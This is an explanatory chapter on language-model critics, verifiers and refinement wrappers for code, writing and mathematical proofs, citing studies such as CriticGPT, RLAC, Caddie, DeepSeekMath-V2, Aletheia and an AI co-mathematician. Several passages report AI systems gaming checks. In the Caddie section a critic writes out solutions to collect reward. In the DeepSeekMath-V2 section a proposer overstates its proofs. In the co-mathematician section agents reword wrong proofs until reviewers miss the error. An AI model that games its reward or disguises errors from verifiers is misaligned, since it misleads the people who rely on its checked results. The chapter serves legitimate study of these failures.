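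### Learning from written criticism

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write criticisms to help people evaluate summaries. The models learned to imitate criticisms that people had written. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism pointed out that the setting was a video game.

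To test the critic, the researchers asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with this help reported about 50% more faults. To check whether they were just accepting bad suggestions, the experiment included misleading summaries whose writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged that 71% of the criticisms made with help were valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

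The models were less impressive as critics of their own work. Revising once with a well-chosen criticism was better than revising once without any. But for a similar amount of computation, Saunders and colleagues seemed to get better results by having the model write several revisions without criticism and pick the best. They also found signs that models can detect a flawed answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, so a critic's score may contain information that its comments leave out.

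### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review Python programs written by ChatGPT. OpenAI uses human ratings to train ChatGPT, and it built CriticGPT to help the raters, who can give faulty code a good rating if they overlook a bug.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in any other folder whose name began with "/safedir" would also pass.

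Rating a criticism is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the program, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which excluded many obvious bugs. The contractors then compared four criticisms of the altered program and scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it invented others and how helpful it was overall.

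The researchers used the overall scores to train a reward model, which predicts such ratings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write criticism that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed programs themselves. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the models' criticism to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, so more expert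 reviewers might have done better.

Training still improved a lot on prompting alone. By a rough extrapolation, a model that was only prompted would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic.

### Faults found and faults invented

A critic that lists more problems tends to catch more real faults but also to report more false ones. Recall and precision describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real faults.

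Suppose a program has 10 faults. A thorough critic reports 12 problems, of which 6 are real, so its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/12, or 50%. A cautious critic reports 4 problems, of which 3 are real. Its precision is higher, at 75%, but its recall is only 30%.

McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to set this balance without retraining the critic. CriticGPT's reviews consist of quoted passages from the program, each followed by a comment. The procedure makes the critic start by quoting a passage and generates four versions of the review. The reward model keeps the best two, and the critic has to quote another passage in each, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

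reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the designer chooses. With three invented candidates, the choice works like this:

| Passages quoted | Reward score | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | **3.4** | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | **4.4** | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | **6.6** |

Raising λ changes the selection from the short review to the long one. The four settings in the experiments produced reviews averaging two to five quoted passages, and the default averaged four. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

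In a wrapper, faults the critic misses limit the repair rate, and faults it invents can raise the damage rate. The balance also depends on how good the drafts are. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 drafts are faulty, it flags 40 faulty drafts and 5 sound ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 faulty drafts and 9 sound ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. CriticGPT's main tests used only programs with known bugs, so they don't show how often it would flag a sound program.

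### People and critics together

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews people wrote alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working alone invented the fewest bugs. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

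McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed both the answer and the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate check, second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers to a similar extent.

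The critic led people to errors that others had missed, but the two percentages come from different groups of answers. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many more errors people would find across the whole set. In the other 76%, the reviewer found no problem that serious. A person can dismiss such a flag, but an automatic reviser might act on it.

### A critic that has to prove its point

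CriticGPT learned from raters' opinions of its criticism. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the critic when a check shows its criticism is correct. For instance, the proposer writes a short biography, and the critic names a claim in it that is likely to be wrong. Separate software, the validator, checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic scores 1 and the proposer 0. If it is right, the scores are reversed. For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test and the validator runs it.

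Both models train on these results, and the proposer can then write without the critic. The two models have opposing roles, but the critic gains nothing from a persuasive false objection because its reward doesn't depend on convincing a judge.

Checking one fact can stand in for checking them all because a text is fully correct only if it passes the check that it is most likely to fail. Let R(a, c) be 1 if text *a* passes check *c* and 0 if it fails. The aim of training is

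max over proposers, min over critics, of the average R(a, c)

so the critic learns to find the weakest point and the proposer learns not to have one.

*RLAC*'s training raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact during training reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. In programming, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran full sets of tests. *RLAC*'s training ran about 41 times fewer tests than that method, although most of the reduction came from using 2,000 problems instead of 22,000.

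Wu and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with average numbers of facts per biography:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic and proposer both learn | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

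Random verdicts removed the whole gain, so the method depends on the outside check. With a fixed critic, the share of correct facts was slightly higher, but only because the proposer wrote fewer facts. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer the fixed critic, which led to one fewer wrong fact but about four fewer correct ones.

The proposer also learned to avoid whatever the fixed critic usually challenged. In the programming experiment, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

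### Keeping criticism up to date

Agents that take many steps to complete a task have the same problem with fixed critics. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's typical failures change during training, so advice that helped early on can later be redundant or misleading. Its method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent. After the agent attempts a task and receives a score, the critic reads both and writes eight diagnoses. The agent then tries again with each one.

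If the score goes from *s* to *s'*, the critic's reward is

ln((1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s' + 0.1))

which gives more credit for improving an attempt that was already good. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Without this adjustment, the critic would have little reason to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts.

The table shows the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent after reinforcement learning, either alone, with a fixed critic, or with a critic that was also trained. WebShop and ALFWorld are the simulated shop and household from the Reflexion experiments. SciWorld simulates science experiments, and DeepSearch requires searching for evidence.

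| Task | No critic | Fixed critic | Learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On two of the four tasks, a fixed critic gave worse results than no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this happened only on SciWorld, where the score fell by nine points. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on outdated diagnoses. A team that upgrades the proposer in a wrapper but keeps an old critic could have a similar problem, although these experiments tested only changes during training.

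Writing tasks have no automatic score, so it is harder to tell whether a criticism helped. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable model may improve a draft while ignoring the criticism. A valid criticism may also fail because the reviser can't carry it out. When they replaced a critic with a larger one, a judge model rated the criticism more highly, but the revised texts improved little more than before. A larger reviser given the same criticism improved the texts much more.

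They therefore trained the critic with a score based on the whole exchange. A judge model reads the task, draft, criticism and revision, and assesses whether the criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it and whether that aspect of the text improves. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter one without this training. Training the writer and critic in turn raised an 8-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, from 72.3 to 76.7. Model judges gave these scores, so some of the gain may reflect what such models score highly rather than what readers would prefer.

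### Can a weaker model criticise a stronger one?

A critic may not need to be as capable as the proposer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model that answered questions, then revised its answers using criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter version, without further training for either model. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

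The researchers repeated this up to 16 times per question and counted a success if any of the final answers was right. They also tried reusing one criticism for every draft answer to the same question. They either picked it at random or used the results to find a helpful one, which had turned a wrong answer right, or a harmful one, which had turned a right answer wrong. The figures are percentages.

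| Criticism | GPQA, 4 tries | GPQA, 16 tries | IFEval, 4 tries | IFEval, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 74.8 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Written for each draft | 77.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| One helpful criticism | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| One random criticism | 72.2 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| One harmful criticism | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

The smaller model's criticism helped on both tests. On GPQA, the harmful criticism removed the gain, and the random criticism removed it with four tries but not with sixteen. On IFEval, the larger model scored about ten points higher than on its first answers even with the harmful criticism. Much of that gain probably came from making a second attempt, but the comparison doesn't include revision without criticism, which would have shown how much.

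Comparing equal numbers of tries also leaves out a difference in computation, because each try with criticism uses two calls to the larger model and one to the smaller, while a try without it uses one call to the larger model. On GPQA, eight plain answers use as many calls to the larger model as four criticised ones and score higher, at 81.3% compared with 77.3%. With twice as many calls, the order reverses, with 83.8% for sixteen plain answers and 86.4% for eight criticised ones. On IFEval, criticised answers score higher in every comparison that matches calls to the larger model.

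These scores are achievable only if something can recognise the right answer among several, which a wrapper often can't do. When the model had one try, criticism raised the GPQA score only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Jin and colleagues then train the larger model to answer as it would after useful criticism, so that it no longer needs the critic.

### An adviser that learns to answer

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), a trained 4-billion-parameter critic improved the performance of much larger models. The method, called Caddie, stops an agent partway through a task and has the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues once with each piece, and the critic, the only model being trained, gets a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times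 per task.

These are the percentage success rates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent. It answered MuSiQue questions by searching either a supplied set of 20 passages or Wikipedia.

| Critic | MuSiQue, 20 passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Same 4B model, only prompted | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, a much stronger model, only prompted | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
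| 4B model trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The trained critic added 25.31 points on MuSiQue with supplied passages, while prompting the same model added less than two. The trained critic also helped agents it had not trained with. Kimi K3's success rate on these questions fell from 38.6% to 30.2% with advice from a prompted Kimi K3, but rose to 51.0% with advice from the small trained critic. The benefits were smaller with Wikipedia search, and one 27-billion-parameter agent gained less than a point.

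Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself instead of a critic. This raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on the supplied passages to 49.7%, slightly higher than adding a critic had. Adding a critic trained for the improved agent raised the score to 63.6%. A trained critic is therefore useful both alongside a trained agent and when a designer can't train the agent.

However, rewarding the critic for the agent's success doesn't ensure that the critic learns to criticise. Suppose good general advice leads to success 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7. A complete, correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1, so training favours writing the solution. When the researchers tried Caddie on step-by-step mathematics, the critic began writing solutions after a few hundred training steps.

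Copying is less of a risk when the agent still has to gather information, but using tools doesn't rule it out. In one search task, the agent had already found the title of the paper it needed. A prompted critic sent it to check an author's affiliation, and the agent used up its budget without giving a valid answer. The trained critic gave better advice, and the agent succeeded, but that advice was to return the title, which was the final answer.

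If a critic supplies the answer, the wrapper's accuracy mostly measures how well the critic can do the task. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Mistral given Llama's worked solutions did only slightly better than Llama alone. A gain that comes from the critic's answers also wouldn't carry over to problems the critic can't solve, where finding faults in someone else's work would be most useful.

Before crediting a gain to criticism, a designer should therefore also test how well the critic does the task alone. Another check is to remove any proposed answer from the critic's comments before the proposer reads them, and see how much of the gain remains.

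## Drafting and checking mathematical proofs

Critics are better suited to mathematical proofs than to most writing, because each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones and a reader can find a fault without knowing another proof. Majority voting helps little, because software can't tally proofs and a correct final answer isn't enough if the argument for it is wrong. Wrappers that write proofs therefore rely on a verifier, a critic that also decides whether to accept the proof.

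### A pipeline for olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils write full proofs for six problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a wrapper for the 2025 problems in which one model fills every role, without web search or other tools:

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt tells it to report a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
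2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and writes a fault report.
4. The model reviews the report and deletes any fault that isn't real. This step is optional.
5. The model corrects the solution, or rewords it where it disagrees with the report, and the wrapper returns to step 3.
6. The wrapper accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times in a row, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

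The pipeline has a second step because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. A second call allowed it another 32,768. Some of the pipeline's gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning tokens rather than from criticism.

The verifier's prompt forbids it to correct anything, so it is less likely to become a second proposer, as Caddie's adviser did. It sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, for example by claiming that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. The verifier skips every step that depends on the error but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and keeps checking, so that it can still find later faults.

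With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems:

| Model | Best of 32 drafts | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Different people graded the results in the two columns. The scores for repeated sampling come from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, and human graders marked the one it selected as the best. Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their proofs, though they published them in full. They give the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.

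The full procedure probably also used a different amount of computation from the 32 drafts. Huang and Yang ran it "some number of times" on each problem, and they don't compare the totals. In the first experiments with Gemini, two of the five solutions also relied on hints, such as a suggestion to use induction. Later runs solved both problems without hints but needed more computation.

A second contest provides better evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place. An outside team ran this test, so the gain doesn't depend on the designers' judgement of their proofs. Much of the gain could still come from the number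 of calls, because the comparison was with the model alone.

### Why five clean passes

Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, that running it again usually caught the errors it had missed, and that it sometimes objected to steps a mathematician would find obvious. They did not measure how often it was wrong.

An example with invented rates, which do not come from their paper, shows what repeated checking can achieve. Suppose that 5% of drafts are right, and that the verifier passes 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong. If the passes are independent, the numbers accepted are:

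| Clean passes required | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 2 | 405 | 380 | 52% |
| 3 | 365 | 76 | 83% |
| 5 | 295 | 3 | 99% |

In general, if a share *p* of drafts is right, and the verifier passes right drafts with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, then after *n* independent passes the share of accepted drafts that are right is

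ptⁿ / (ptⁿ + (1 − p)fⁿ)

Each check that a draft passes multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, which is 4.5 here. The odds start at 1 to 19, and five passes raise them to about 97 to 1. However, 205 of the 500 right drafts fail at least one check. Unless revision improves the drafts, the wrapper also has to produce about 34 for each one it accepts.

All of this depends on the five checks being independent. If they are fully correlated, the verifier gives a draft the same verdict every time. The 450 right drafts and 1,900 wrong ones that pass the first check then pass the other four as well, and the share of passing drafts that are right stays at 19%.

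Even a slight correlation between checks can make accepted drafts much less reliable. Suppose that 2% of wrong drafts contain an error the verifier can never detect, and that the other wrong drafts pass often enough that each check still passes 20% of wrong drafts overall. After five checks, the accepted drafts include 190 with undetectable errors and about 2 other wrong ones, so only 61% are right. Ten checks would lower that share to 48%, because the extra checks reject more right drafts but none of those 190.

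Huang and Yang's five passes use the same model and prompt, so they must fall somewhere between independent and fully correlated. They remark that a second run usually catches a missed error, which suggests that the passes are at least partly independent. They propose having different models check the same proof, in the hope that one would notice errors that another missed.

### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

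Huang and Yang relied on prompts alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its verifier instead. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof, listing its faults, and then predict the score. If the experts gave *s* and the verifier predicted *s'*, its reward was

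1 − |s' − s|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if every fault it lists is made up. A reviser that worked from such a list would change sound steps and leave the real error in place.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, the meta-verifier, which reads the proof and the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier rated the quality, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

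The proposer also had to learn to assess its own proofs accurately. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model presents it as correct and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1.

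As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the scoring of new training examples. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported faults are real. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof receives 1. The software discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

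By the end, a single model could write proofs and verify them. For the hardest contests, the wrapper started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. This first step takes 4,160 calls if each proof and analysis is generated separately. The wrapper then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults, and had the model write a revision for each proof-analysis pair. This continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

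The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematical experts marked the proofs, but Shao and colleagues name no independent graders. They also don't report how well the system would have done with the same amount of computation but without the verifier's analyses. All three contests use problems that people can solve in a few hours, so the results don't show how well such a verifier would work on research.

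### Aletheia on open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it in ordinary language and a reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the verifier approves the solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit. Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces invented references, but it still sometimes cites a real paper for a result that the paper doesn't contain.

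The verifier sees the finished solution without the thinking that led to it. Feng and colleagues found that this helped the model notice flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that it may overlook them because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

In December 2025, Aletheia attempted 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, then had mathematicians examine every answer that its verifier had let through:

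| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted as potentially correct | 212 |
| Accepted answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, and only 13 (6.5%) were both correct and meaningful. For nine of those 13, people had already published a solution. The other four appear to be new, though two of them solve only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

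The verifier was still useful because it discarded 488 of the 700 answers, and the team could not have checked all 700 by hand. Nobody examined the discarded answers, so the number of correct solutions among them is unknown.

The 50 answers that were correct but did not address the intended question are a different kind of failure from the 137 flawed ones. Some problem statements contained transcription errors or omissions that made them trivial. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia, which had not received the database's list of conventions, used the wrong one. It also tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. Repeated checking will not catch a misreading that the verifier also accepts.

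Human experts did not always agree either. Five mathematicians marked Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four considered it correct, but the fifth objected that an important step was described as "standard" and not proved. They discussed the disagreement but could not resolve it.

Aletheia's accepted answers were far more reliable on easier problems. FutureMath Basic is Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, and FirstProof is a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The FirstProof row combines two runs with different versions of Gemini.

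| Problems | Questions answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| FirstProof, two runs | 12 of 20 | 9 of 12 |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 technically correct, 13 meaningful |

One likely reason is that a larger share of drafts is right when the problems are easier. In the invented example, 19% of the drafts accepted after one pass were right. If half of all the drafts had been right, that figure would have been 82%. The Erdős test also used an older and weaker version of Gemini than the other three tests. Either way, designers can't use a verifier's record on exercises to predict how it will do on open questions.

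The FirstProof result is usually reported as six out of ten problems solved, which counts a problem if either of two runs got it right. Both runs answered the same six problems, but experts judged two answers inadequate in one run and one in the other. Someone with only one run would not have known which of its answers to trust.

To see what the loop added, Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think alone the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered meaningfully. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. That result favours the wrapper, but so did the choice of problems, because Aletheia had already solved all 13 and Deep Think could only match it or do worse. The comparison on olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises doesn't have this flaw, and Aletheia scored higher on both than Deep Think did at any amount of computation tested.

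A stricter verifier can do much better on research problems. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source wrapper whose verifier accepted only 17 of 214 proofs, and experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17. Its designers separated the prover from the verifier because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. They also made the prover mark the key original steps of each proof, because models had been working through the easy parts and skipping the hard ones. Because only 17 proofs were accepted, the true share of accepted proofs that are sound could still be as low as about 84%. The 214 proofs also came from only 18 research projects.

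### Reviewers that have to approve

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes a larger system for working mathematicians that includes verifiers. A coordinating agent discusses the question with the user and divides the work into parallel streams, such as a literature review or an attempted proof. Each stream produces a report, and several reviewer agents check the report's logic, references and code. The stream can finish only when every reviewer approves. If it can't satisfy them, it passes the problem to the coordinator, and the user sees a warning that the report may have unresolved faults.

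The warning helped Marc Lackenby, one of the system's first users, work on an open question in group theory. The system showed him a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as flawed. He saw that the strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote up a complete proof. A fully automatic loop might have discarded that draft. A reviewer agent had also originally suggested the method, so here too the critic supplied part of the answer.

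Zheng and colleagues describe two ways the review fails. Sometimes an agent can't repair its argument and keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. The proof is still wrong, and the error is now harder for people to find too. Such cases are relatively rare, but they show that revising against a verifier selects for errors the verifier misses, much like the 190 drafts in the invented example. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of rejection and revision.

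Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of its mathematics benchmark. Epoch entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), the highest score any system had reached by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%.

The 29-point gap reflects the whole system, and review is only one part of it. The co-mathematician could search the literature, build software over many hours and generate unlimited tokens within 48 hours, whereas Epoch normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a fixed token limit. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel work, reviews and tools together, but they did not test the system without the reviewers to measure how much review contributed.

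### How long a wrapper's lead lasts

A new model may soon do as well alone as an older model does with a wrapper, but benchmark scores are an awkward way to measure this. The co-mathematician scored 48% on the original Tier 4, which can't be compared directly with scores on the corrected set Epoch released in June 2026.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch's review found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, so Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. When a reference answer is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so even a perfect system could have scored well below 100% on the original set. A higher score on the corrected set could therefore be due partly to the corrections and partly to a better model.

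*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped to write Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark, reports that people expected models to stay below 5% on the first three tiers for years, but scores reached 10 to 25% within months. Thirty mathematicians then met in May 2025 to invent harder problems, of the kind a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. OpenAI helped to fund the benchmark.

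Results on olympiad problems changed in a similar way. Huang and Yang's pipeline failed to solve Problem 6 from 2025 with any of the three models. By January 2026, a newer version of Deep Think could solve it with simple prompting and a very large amount of computation, though the problem had been public for six months. The new version also needed about a hundredth of its predecessor's computation to reach the same scores on olympiad problems.

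The next generation of models, which here arrived within months, may therefore do as well without a wrapper as the current generation does with one. But the wrapper can also switch to a new model, and the co-mathematician, which runs on commercially available models, needs no special training to do so. The scores don't show how much it would add to a newer model. That would be better tested on problems the new model still gets wrong, because a benchmark it had nearly solved would leave few wrong answers to correct.

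### Formal proof checkers

Verifiers that read ordinary language can miss errors. A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids this by requiring the theorem and its proof to be written in a precise computer language. The software confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. If a proof contains a gap, it doesn't compile, and the error message points to the step that failed.

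In terms of the earlier example, the chance that a wrong proof passes is zero, so one draft passing is enough, even if only one in a million is right. A wrapper can also let the proposer revise against the checker indefinitely, since rewording an invalid step will never get it accepted.

This approach has done about as well as ordinary-language proofs in competitions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes in Lean, contributed to a silver-medal score at the 2024 IMO, using a great deal of computation. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025, the same number as Huang and Yang's pipeline. Beyond competitions, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems from Astra, a model it had not yet made public, all with proofs certified in Lean.

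The main obstacle is translating proofs into formal language. Mathematicians have formalised only a small part of the research literature, so a proof that cites a published theorem in one line may first need a formal proof of that theorem. Formal proofs are also long and hard to read, as Huang and Yang point out, which makes them less useful to a mathematician who wants to understand or extend the argument. A wrapper can combine the two methods by developing an argument in ordinary language and then formalising it, at least where the necessary background exists in Lean.

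Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. It would have rejected the 137 flawed answers to Erdős problems, but it could have accepted all 50 that were valid but didn't answer the intended question. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question, whose wording the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

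## Many roles and a tournament: Google's AI co-scientist

A new idea about a disease is harder to check than a proof because its steps may all sound plausible and the experiment that would settle it can take months. Google's AI co-scientist, first described in February 2025, therefore ranks hypotheses by comparing them with one another, and scientists choose which to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper with six specialised roles, all running on Gemini 2.0. A supervisor decides which role gets the next share of computing time.

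### One question through the system

In the paper's running example, a scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex could cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The nuclear pore complex is a gateway into and out of the cell's nucleus. Phosphorylation is the attachment of phosphate groups, which can change how a protein works.

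The wrapper first turns the request into a list of constraints and criteria, such as whether ideas must be new. The supervisor then queues tasks, which the roles work through in parallel.

The generation agent proposes hypotheses by searching the web, summarising what it finds and building on the summary. It can also simulate a discussion among experts, or work from a chain of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they proved true.

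The reflection agent is the critic. It starts with a quick review, without web search, to discard obviously flawed ideas. Those that survive get a full review with a literature search. In a deeper check, the agent splits a hypothesis into assumptions and judges each one separately, out of context. If an assumption is false, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it, because later revision can fix a minor error. Another review looks for puzzling results in published experiments that the hypothesis might explain. In the ALS example, this review found nothing important.

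The ranking agent runs the tournament, helped by a proximity agent that groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates. The evolution agent then combines the leading hypotheses, simplifies them or uses the literature to fill gaps in their reasoning. Each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis alongside the original, so a bad revision won't displace a good original if the ranking agent ranks the two correctly.

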